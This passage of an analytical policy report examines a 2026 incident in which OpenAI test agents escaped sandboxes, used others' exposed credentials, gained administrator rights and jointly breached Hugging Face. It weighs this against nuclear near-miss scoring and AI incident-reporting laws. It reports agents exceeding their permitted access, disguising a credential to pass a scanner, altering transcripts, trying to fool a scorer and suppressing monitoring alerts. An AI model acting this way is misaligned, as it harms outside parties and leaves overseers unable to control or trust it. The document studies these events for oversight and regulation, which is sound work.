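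OpenAI did nothing to end the attack because it did not know about it. Many of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about other activity inside its network, and that its staff found the link to Hugging Face the next day.

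California's attorney general gives a different version in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. The difference affects any score because OpenAI's monitoring worked late in one version and not at all in the other.

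### The events before July

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes earlier trouble in a different kind of test, the limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to post some results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website. In another case it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day its staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face incident, and reported no serious circumvention since restoring access to that model.

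The events that led more directly to July happened in training runs and security tests.

| Date (2026) | Event | What OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the software service and fails | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving each other messages; one uses a credential it found online to search Hugging Face for a file | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
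| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
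| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks the service out | Responders found the compromise, took the service offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw | OpenAI had restarted its security tests on 7 July |

California alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That access could have served as a warning only if someone at OpenAI knew about it before 11 July.

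The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

The total for OpenAI alone is uncertain. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The larger figure is self-reported and is not a count of successful attacks. If both figures use the same definition, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. An outsider would have needed to know that share to estimate the danger from published incidents, just as an aviation regulator needs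 to know what fraction of near-misses pilots report.

### Would the earlier events have forecast July's?

The May and June events share a causal path with the breach. In each case, the agents left messages and used the same software service and the same kind of exposed credentials. In May they were already looking for test material at Hugging Face. Someone who had read the whole table on 6 July could reasonably have forecast that agents would get out again and that Hugging Face was a likely destination, but it would have been much harder to forecast that 700 of them would cooperate in an attack.

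Nobody had all the information. An internal team noticed something in late May, on-call staff handled the alert in June, and incident responders found the compromise in July. OpenAI says that when the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. Workers at Davis-Besse had likewise noticed separate effects of the corrosion without seeing what they meant together. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings, and the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

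Judging whether an event was foreseeable also requires counting the warnings that weren't followed by a major breach. If only one of the 80 incidents had consequences on the scale of July's, a rule that treated every loss of control as the start of a major breach would have been wrong 79 times out of 80. The rule might still have been a good one, because stopping a test for a few days does little harm. Stopping 80 tests would be worthwhile if one of the stops prevented a breach more than 80 times as harmful as a stop. The ratio is very rough, because the 80 incidents probably vary widely in severity and some happened after July.

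A simple count of incidents would have been a poor guide to the risk. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data the agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system had also become more frequent during training.

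These two rising trends are the best candidates for leading indicators in the case. But OpenAI found them after the breach, in a training run it chose because of the breach. To learn whether they predict anything, OpenAI would have to measure them in other runs, including runs whose models never attacked anybody. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The claim may well be true, but the engineers who improved the system already knew what it had to catch.

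### Where the nuclear calculation stops

The NRC's calculation for an initiating event works here up to a point.

An analyst scoring a near-miss first has to name the catastrophe. Hugging Face suffered a real breach, so the July incident was a near-miss only in relation to something worse. For reactors, everyone uses core damage. For AI agents, the catastrophe might be an attack that spreads to thousands of companies, or a group of agents that hides inside its developer's systems and can't be removed. Different barriers prevent each catastrophe, so the same event scores differently for each.

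Take the first, in the form of harmful code spreading from Hugging Face to its users. The barriers then look like this.

| Barrier | Condition in July |
|---|---|
| Safeguards in OpenAI's products | OpenAI had left them out for the test |
| The agents' own restraint | Failed: over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack |
| Isolation from each other and from the internet | Failed |
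| OpenAI's monitoring and response | Raised alerts in June and early July, but missed the attack |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Failed on 41 servers and in parts of its wider systems |
| Control over changes to Hugging Face's software | Held: an agent proposed a change to a private repository, but it never reached a release |
| Hugging Face's detection and response | Held, after about two and a half days |
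| Users' own defences | Not needed |

The last three barriers would also have had to fail for the catastrophe to happen. The analyst needs a failure probability for each, but no one has the data to estimate them. An optimist might choose 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which multiply to 5 × 10⁻⁵, an ordinary precursor on the NRC's scale. A pessimist might choose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.03, far into the "significant" category. The two estimates differ by a factor of 600, and neither assessor can show that the other is wrong.

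More data would help estimate how often some of these barriers fail. Hugging Face, for example, could test how often its reviewers catch a harmful change. But it is doubtful that isolation has a usual failure rate, as a diesel generator does, because the agents it contains can search for new ways out. When OpenAI blocked the route its agents had been using and restarted the tests on 7 July, agents reached the internet by another route within about a day. An analyst would have been wrong to assume that repairing the barrier had restored its old reliability.

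The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. Once one agent had found a way out, it could tell the others, and they could all use it. Nuclear analysts correct for two diesel generators that share a fault, but a list of independent barriers with fixed probabilities can't represent agents telling each other how to get out.

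An agreed event tree, a diagram of the paths from a first failure to a named catastrophe, would partly solve this problem because assessors would all be estimating the same quantities. Until one exists, a figure such as 0.03 would give a regulator false confidence.

### Counting the barriers that are left

A simpler score ranks events without attaching probabilities, as Europe's aviation scheme does. Suppose the catastrophe is widespread harm outside the developer that nobody can quickly reverse, and the assessor counts how many of four barriers are left:

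1. the model's own safeguards and restraint;
2. isolation from other systems;
3. the developer's ability to notice and stop the agents;
4. the defences and response of whoever the agents reach.

A score of 4 means that the event removed no protection, and a score of 0 means that only chance or the agents' own aims prevented something worse. The table applies this scale to four events. The strict assessor gives no credit to a barrier that was breached or slow, while the lenient one credits any barrier that could still have helped.

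| Event | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May, failed attempt to reach the internet | 2 | 3 |
| 26 May, internet access and use of exposed credentials | 1 | 2 |
| 26 June – 5 July, administrator rights over the service | 1 | 2 |
| 11–13 July, breach of Hugging Face | 0 | 2 |

The assessors differ by one point on the first three events and by two on the fourth. For July, the lenient assessor credits Hugging Face for cutting off the agents and OpenAI for the monitoring that raised an alert on 19 July. The strict assessor replies that OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack had ended, and that many agents had already stopped for unknown reasons before Hugging Face shut them out. A worse fault in the lenient scores is that they rate July no more serious than late May.

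The gap between the July scores halves if scorers are also told to credit a barrier only when it acts before the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's monitoring then earns no credit for July, and the lenient score falls to 1. The remaining disagreement is about Hugging Face's response. A regulator could accept that disagreement by attaching the same consequence to scores of 0 and 1.

Real assessors have disagreed more than these invented ones. Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote a personal essay about the breach, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, she judges it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which is an estimate of distance rather than probability. She bases it on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how much they deceived. The agents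 were trying to fool an automated scorer, but she thinks they could easily have fooled human investigators if they had tried.

OpenAI describes the breach as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products.

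Both views are defensible, but a score for this event should use the barriers as they were that week. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction comes from a barrier that was absent in July, and the NRC gives no credit for equipment out of service for testing. Cotra's estimate draws partly on what she expects more capable models to do soon. Both the barrier and her expectations are useful for forecasting the next event.

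Later findings have made the third barrier look weaker. Wijk and colleagues had already found that agents altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, though only in small tests. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later OpenAI published research that found that more capable models were harder to supervise. An assessor who counts monitoring as a separate barrier now has to consider whether the agents could have switched it off.

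Scoring a near-miss by the barriers that remained also requires someone to inspect those barriers. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not include how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or whether the July events belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did is excellent, but a score based on it would still depend mostly on OpenAI's own claims about the remaining barriers. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the law should force companies to accept outside investigators once an incident passes a preset severity.

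### Pauses by choice and pauses by rule

OpenAI paused work several times, but the pauses did not match how serious the events were. It stopped internal use of the long-horizon model after that model got round its restrictions, before the company knew of any serious harm. On 27 June, staff let the test continue while agents were using the software service to reach other systems. In early July the company took the service offline, but tests were running again two days later. It stopped all work with the research model only after the breach, ending the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and all training and use of the model on 25 July.

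The NRC's action matrix is meant to prevent this kind of inconsistency by fixing the response before anyone knows which plant it will affect. A comparable rule for AI tests might have required a company to stop all tests of the same kind after any loss of isolation, until it found the cause. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, when a team noticed the forbidden internet access, more than six weeks before the breach, and the person on call on 27 June would have had no decision to make.

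The condition for restarting is at least as important as the one for stopping. By 7 July OpenAI had found a flaw, blocked it and reported it. A rule that required only a repair would have let the tests resume that day, and the breach would still have happened. NRC inspectors also ask whether an operator has looked for the same problem elsewhere. Here that would have meant asking why agents kept attacking the service and what other ways through it they might find. The leaders who did not know about the message board would probably have learned of it from an honest answer.

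OpenAI is now writing its own schedule, which it plans to use to define which behaviour requires escalation and the response to each level of severity. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. This is close to an action matrix, except that the company can change it or depart from it without telling anyone. An early test went badly, if the state's account is right. On 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but they didn't stop the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people intervened.

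There are two good arguments for leaving companies some discretion. The first is that a schedule can omit behaviour few people expect. One written in April 2026 might not have mentioned agents leaving each other notes, though this problem is manageable if the rule refers to lost barriers instead of particular kinds of behaviour. The second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a company that expects to have to stop its tests whenever it finds an event has a reason to search less thoroughly. Most of the precursors in this case would have been easy to leave undiscovered. OpenAI had to search back through its records to reconstruct much of the May timeline, and it chose to let outsiders study the July transcripts. Wijk and colleagues admit that, while drafting and editing, they kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

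## What AI laws count as a reportable event

OpenAI told the public about the July breach voluntarily and decided how much the outside investigators could examine. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government. In most of the incidents these laws define, someone has already been harmed.

### California's four kinds of incident

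California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident.

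| Incident | Must harm have occurred? | What the developer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | Yes | A death or bodily injury resulted |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes | Harm resulted, probably to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes | It caused a death or bodily injury |
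| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No | The deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. News outlets would probably cover an event on that scale before the report was due.

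The rule on *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, has a different problem, because a developer may never know that a theft has become reportable. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights and the developer finds out the next day. The theft isn't reportable yet. The thief removes the model's safeguards and sells copies, and eight months later a buyer uses one in an attack that injures somebody. The theft is now a critical safety incident, but the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers.

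Only the fourth kind of incident is a precursor.

The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Cal OES, the emergency office, also accepts reports from the public through its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The state could also learn of precursors through risk summaries. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. But a company that treats an escaped agent as a routine security problem may never include it in such an assessment. The provision that lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government doesn't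 mention these summaries.

### The changes of September 2025

The drafters added much of the harm requirement late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes an earlier and much broader definition.

| Event | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
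| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold | Committee proposed adding it | Not included |

San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, dates the change on stolen weights to 5 September, a week before the Assembly's vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a second analysis, under the same title, for 11 September. It lists the narrowing to incidents that "actually result in harm" among several concessions to opponents. A spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy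 groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's staff could not tell the Public Press who had asked for particular edits, so the record doesn't show why the drafters stopped requiring reports of theft.

California removed the clearer of its two precursors and made the vaguer one harder to satisfy. A security team can often establish from access logs that somebody copied a model's weights, but experts can argue indefinitely about whether an act of deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

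Under the committee's proposed fifth kind of incident, a developer would have reported the first time a model was measured reaching a danger threshold in the developer's own safety plan, even if nothing had failed. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The July 2025 proposal would have required the company to notify the state within 15 days. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that set them high would have less to report.

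SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, under which stolen weights also count if the theft damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not add to what developers must report.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage. The incidents included theft or escape of a model, loss of control, and a model acting without a user's request.

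New York therefore applied to every kind of incident a test like the one California applies only to deception. A theft of model weights would have been reportable before anyone used the stolen copy, as long as it showed that risk had increased. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be a "huge, huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure.

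According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final amended act replaces that definition with California's definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI.

A shared definition means developers don't have to analyse the same event separately for California, New York and Illinois. But if an event falls outside California's definition, the developer usually won't have to report it in the other two states either.

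### Europe's "serious incident"

The European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several outcomes. The deadline for reporting the incident depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
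| A death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | Yes | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| Infringement of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights | Not necessarily physical or financial harm | 15 days |

Europe's thresholds are much lower than California's threshold for a catastrophe, since one death is enough. But the definition still leaves out most precursors. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity and engineers restored it within an hour, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The company would not have to report the blackout unless it had one of the other listed outcomes, even if only one backup had prevented a much longer blackout. The NRC lists a loss of outside power as a precursor because the plant then depends on its backups to prevent an accident.

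The provision on fundamental rights is a partial exception, because a company can infringe a legal duty without injuring anyone. It is also the hardest to apply, since a developer would have to identify every relevant duty, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would appear in its data.

Near-misses appear in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of the most capable models can sign. Under Measure 1.3, a near-miss may be grounds for a company to reassess its safety framework, and under Measure 2.1, companies consider near-misses when they identify a model's risks.

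Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment and staff stop it within an hour. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory might have to ask whether its framework still works, and under Measure 2.1, it would take the escape into account when it lists what could go wrong. Neither measure by itself requires the signatory to tell anyone outside the company about the escape.

A reassessment is still useful because it can prevent a repeat. A serious review of the framework might have delayed OpenAI's restart of its security tests in July 2026. But this only helps if the company notices the near-miss and judges it important.

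### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement describes the law's purpose but doesn't explain which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

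Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the breach met the definition. Nobody was hurt, so it could qualify only as deception of the developer, and for that every element in the table must be present. The arguments are mostly theirs, and the rest come from the wording of the law and the record of the breach.

| Element | Argument that the breach qualifies | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
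| Deceptive techniques against the developer | The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | They got round the restrictions that kept them off the internet | They wanted a good score, and evading controls was incidental |
| Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company | OpenAI had removed safeguards precisely to see how well the models could attack |
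| Shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked a company without human direction, which the law names as a route to catastrophe | The cost was limited, and the event was far from 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |

Snow and the two lawyers gave their views before the outside investigators published their findings on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators then found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

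The law's exception for tests is also narrow. It excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and a test of hacking ability doesn't obviously fit that description. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which implies a broader exception.

The remaining element is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential damage, so "materially" must exclude some increases. But the incident only has to show that the risk is higher than before, not that a catastrophe was close. Several hundred agents cooperating in an attack that nobody had ordered is fairly good evidence of that. After August, the state's definite "no" is harder to defend than the lawyers' view that the answer is unclear.

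The deadline makes the problem worse. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, as it says, a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before the investigators published their evidence of altered transcripts. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate to find out whether it must report, although a report is meant to tell the government that there is something to investigate. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later, but that helps only if the developer has already concluded that the event qualifies.

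The breach would have been easier to classify under the earlier drafts. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, deception counted even without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk, and a loss of control counted if it damaged property. The breach would probably have met at least one of those tests. It would also have had a good chance of qualifying under the New York act as passed, because the agents acted on their own and escaped control, although someone would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm.

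None of this would have given the state much warning under the enacted law. When agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's internal software service in late June, they injured nobody, and probably nobody could have shown an increase in catastrophic risk within 15 days. Even on a generous reading of the law, California would have learned about the breach but not the events that led up to it.

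Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or a May incident in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out whether rules of this kind work on real cases. They built their own set of criteria from AI laws and from rules in public health, finance and other fields, then applied it to ten incidents. The criteria ask, in order:

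1. whether AI was a cause;
2. whether the law excludes the field, such as military use;
3. whether the incident involved help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of weights or loss of developer control, any of which leads to immediate escalation;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor judges them together;
5. what kind of harm occurred and how severe it was;
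6. whether containing it needs other countries' help;
7. whether it did permanent damage across borders;
8. whether it was a near-miss that revealed a wider weakness.

The result "escalate" means an incident needs an international response, "alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
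| Escalate | State-linked hackers using an AI coding tool for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; propaganda planted in chatbots' training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged poison plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

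The exposed database shows how a near-miss criterion can catch an event that a rule based on harm would miss. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, any of which a criminal might have used. Little harm had occurred, but the eighth criterion still produced an alert.

The researchers were testing their own criteria on cases picked to cover different types of risk, so the five escalations out of ten don't measure how any existing law performs. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. The escalations for deepfakes and psychological harm look especially uncertain. The researchers report that the combined incidents passed the severity test, which requires level 4 out of 5, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. They also report that the scale has no way of adding categories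 together, so the assessors must have relied on their own judgement to pass these two.

The more useful result is a list of four design faults that the researchers find in current laws.

A rule that requires a report only after harm occurs can fail when the developer can't see the harm. For example, a developer may know that somebody has stolen its weights without knowing what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate reports where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. They compare this to the international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an epidemic. The paper's criticism quotes SB 53's whistleblower definition, which counts property damage. It applies more strongly to the law's reporting definition,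 which is narrower.

A law that judges each incident alone can miss harm that builds up across many incidents. At its peak, one chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, but the total was severe. DORA, the European rules for banks and other financial firms, requires them to combine related computer failures that share a root cause. The NRC likewise looks for overlapping faults before it accepts a low score. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up.

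The paper cites the European provision on fundamental rights as a threshold that nobody can apply, and California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as one that leaves a gap. DORA uses several smaller thresholds, including disruption to more than 10 percent of users, a failure lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

**Reporting continuous harms** OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harm like this has no single start date. The researchers propose agreeing on categories of harm, measuring them continuously, and requiring a report when a rate rises abnormally above its baseline. They admit that there isn't yet enough data to set reliable baselines.

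Tying reports to single events is also a problem for loss of control. The most promising leading indicators in OpenAI's records were rates, such as how often agents shared data they were not meant to share. A company could see such a rate double during training without any single event that a current law would require it to report.

Some of what the paper calls under-detection is deliberate. California's legislature wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophes, so it unsurprisingly doesn't cover propaganda or deepfakes. The criticism about stolen weights is stronger because the law was meant to address that risk.

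### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

The main argument for a harm-based trigger is that it is more certain. Companies and officials can usually agree that a person has died, but they may disagree about whether a model deceived anyone. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told California's legislators that vague definitions could expose companies to investigation based on "assumptions about what a model might enable". Other trade associations objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days and could face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork mistake.

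This is a good argument against SB 53's wording on deception, but a weaker one against triggers that come before harm in general, because people can be certain that an event happened even if it caused no harm.

| | Fairly easy to establish | Hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Harm required | A death caused by a machine on site | An injury caused with stolen weights |
| No harm required | Theft of weights; an agent reaching a forbidden network | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |

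A drafter can therefore have a clear rule without waiting for injuries, by choosing events from the lower left of the table.

The second argument is that wider duties would burden companies. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could become a "moat" that protects established firms from smaller competitors. But he was talking about a proposal to make developers monitor models during training, which needs staff and computing power. Writing a four-item report costs much less, and SB 53 applies only to companies that train very large models.

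Opponents of wider triggers also have reason to worry that trivial reports will hide the important ones, as can happen with air traffic controllers' mandatory reports. AI developers would probably file far fewer reports than controllers do. According to California's complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents roughly 80 times. If each of the five companies that the San Francisco Public Press identified as covered by SB 53 did so 80 times in a year, the state would receive 400 reports, more than twice as many as the NRC screened in 2024. An emergency office could manage 400 short reports, though it would need some technical staff to sort them.

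Another advantage of a harm-based trigger is that it gives a company no reason to avoid finding precursors, because finding one creates no duty to report it.

### The case for reporting before harm

The best argument for an earlier trigger is that the government learns something it wouldn't otherwise know. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law covers only mass casualties, the reports will contain little that the public hasn't already heard. The two would choose reportable events by how much each is likely to change the government's understanding of the risk. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other events could be reportable without proof of either.

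They also propose ways to reduce the burden of reporting. A company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice at first and a full account later. It could put less urgent events into periodic reports, with names removed and figures combined so that it isn't punished for finding its own problems. In return, the agency would have the power to ask follow-up questions and to revise the list of reportable events as it learned which ones mattered.

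Their proposal differs most from current law in how the list is revised. Under SB 53, no agency can change the definition of a critical safety incident by regulation, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review it requires from California's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

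### OpenAI's request, and the position in December 2026

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had declined to support until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

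The proposed definition would have been an improvement because it covers the breach of Hugging Face without anyone having to prove deception or a rise in catastrophic risk. Its use of the word "could" also suggests that an attempt might count even if it failed.

But this definition requires that a third party's controls be compromised. In late June and early July, the agents took over a software service inside OpenAI's own network. This compromised OpenAI's controls and possibly nobody else's, so the company might not have had to treat it as a serious incident, even though it was the last clear opportunity to stop the tests before the breach. A definition based on the loss of the developer's own barriers would have included it.

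The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. In September, Mission Local still described the original reporting requirements. Wiener said he believed the breach would have been covered by SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the breach, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. The lawsuit has already put more information on the public record than a report under SB 53 would have, including the claim about more than 80 losses of control.

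The first official figures will come from an annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027. It will cover the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by the same date. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed the bill, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A report that listed no incidents wouldn't show whether companies were complying, because under the office's reading of the law a company could comply fully without having to report the Hugging Face breach.

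## How to draft a precursor rule that can carry legal weight

A legislature can require a company to report a precursor. It can also make the precursor grounds for inspecting the company, requiring it to prove that it took enough care, halting the activity, imposing a fine, or letting courts award damages. The more severe the consequence, the more a drafter has to show about the precursor that triggers it.

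### Seven legal effects, from a record to damages

| Legal effect | Link to catastrophe needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | A plausible path from the event to a catastrophe | A useless record costs little, and nobody can recreate a missing one |
| Reporting | The same, for an event that staff can recognise | An official has to read each report |
| Inspection | Some evidence that firms with more of these events have worse problems | Inspections take up staff time on both sides |
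| Shifted burden of proof | Good evidence that the event usually means a safeguard was inadequate | A careful firm with poor records may lose |
| Condition on continued operation | Good reason to expect something worse before the firm finds the cause | A halt is expensive even for a blameless firm |
| Fine | A real risk to somebody, which the firm could have prevented | Punishment needs fault, however large the possible catastrophe |
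| Damages | None to compensate an injury; a numerical probability to charge for a catastrophe that did not happen | The size of the award depends on that probability |

A rough calculation shows why the milder effects need so little evidence. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and the right response to a precursor would halve the chance of it. The table uses invented costs to give the chance of catastrophe at which each response would pay for itself.

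| Response | Cost | Worthwhile if the event's chance of leading to catastrophe is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Report that prompts a fix | $20,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Inspection | $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two-week halt to all testing | $50 million | 1 in 100 |

Of the two imaginary assessors of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, one put its chance of ending in catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 and the other at 3 in 100. Both would want a report, but only the pessimist would want an inspection or a halt. A drafter can therefore require reports without settling their disagreement. A narrower halt needs less evidence to justify it. If stopping one kind of test costs $500,000, it is worth doing at the same probability of catastrophe as an inspection.

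This reasoning doesn't extend to fines. A regulator can inspect a blameless company because the inspection might prevent something terrible, but that possibility is not a reason to punish it.

### Truck wheels that broke

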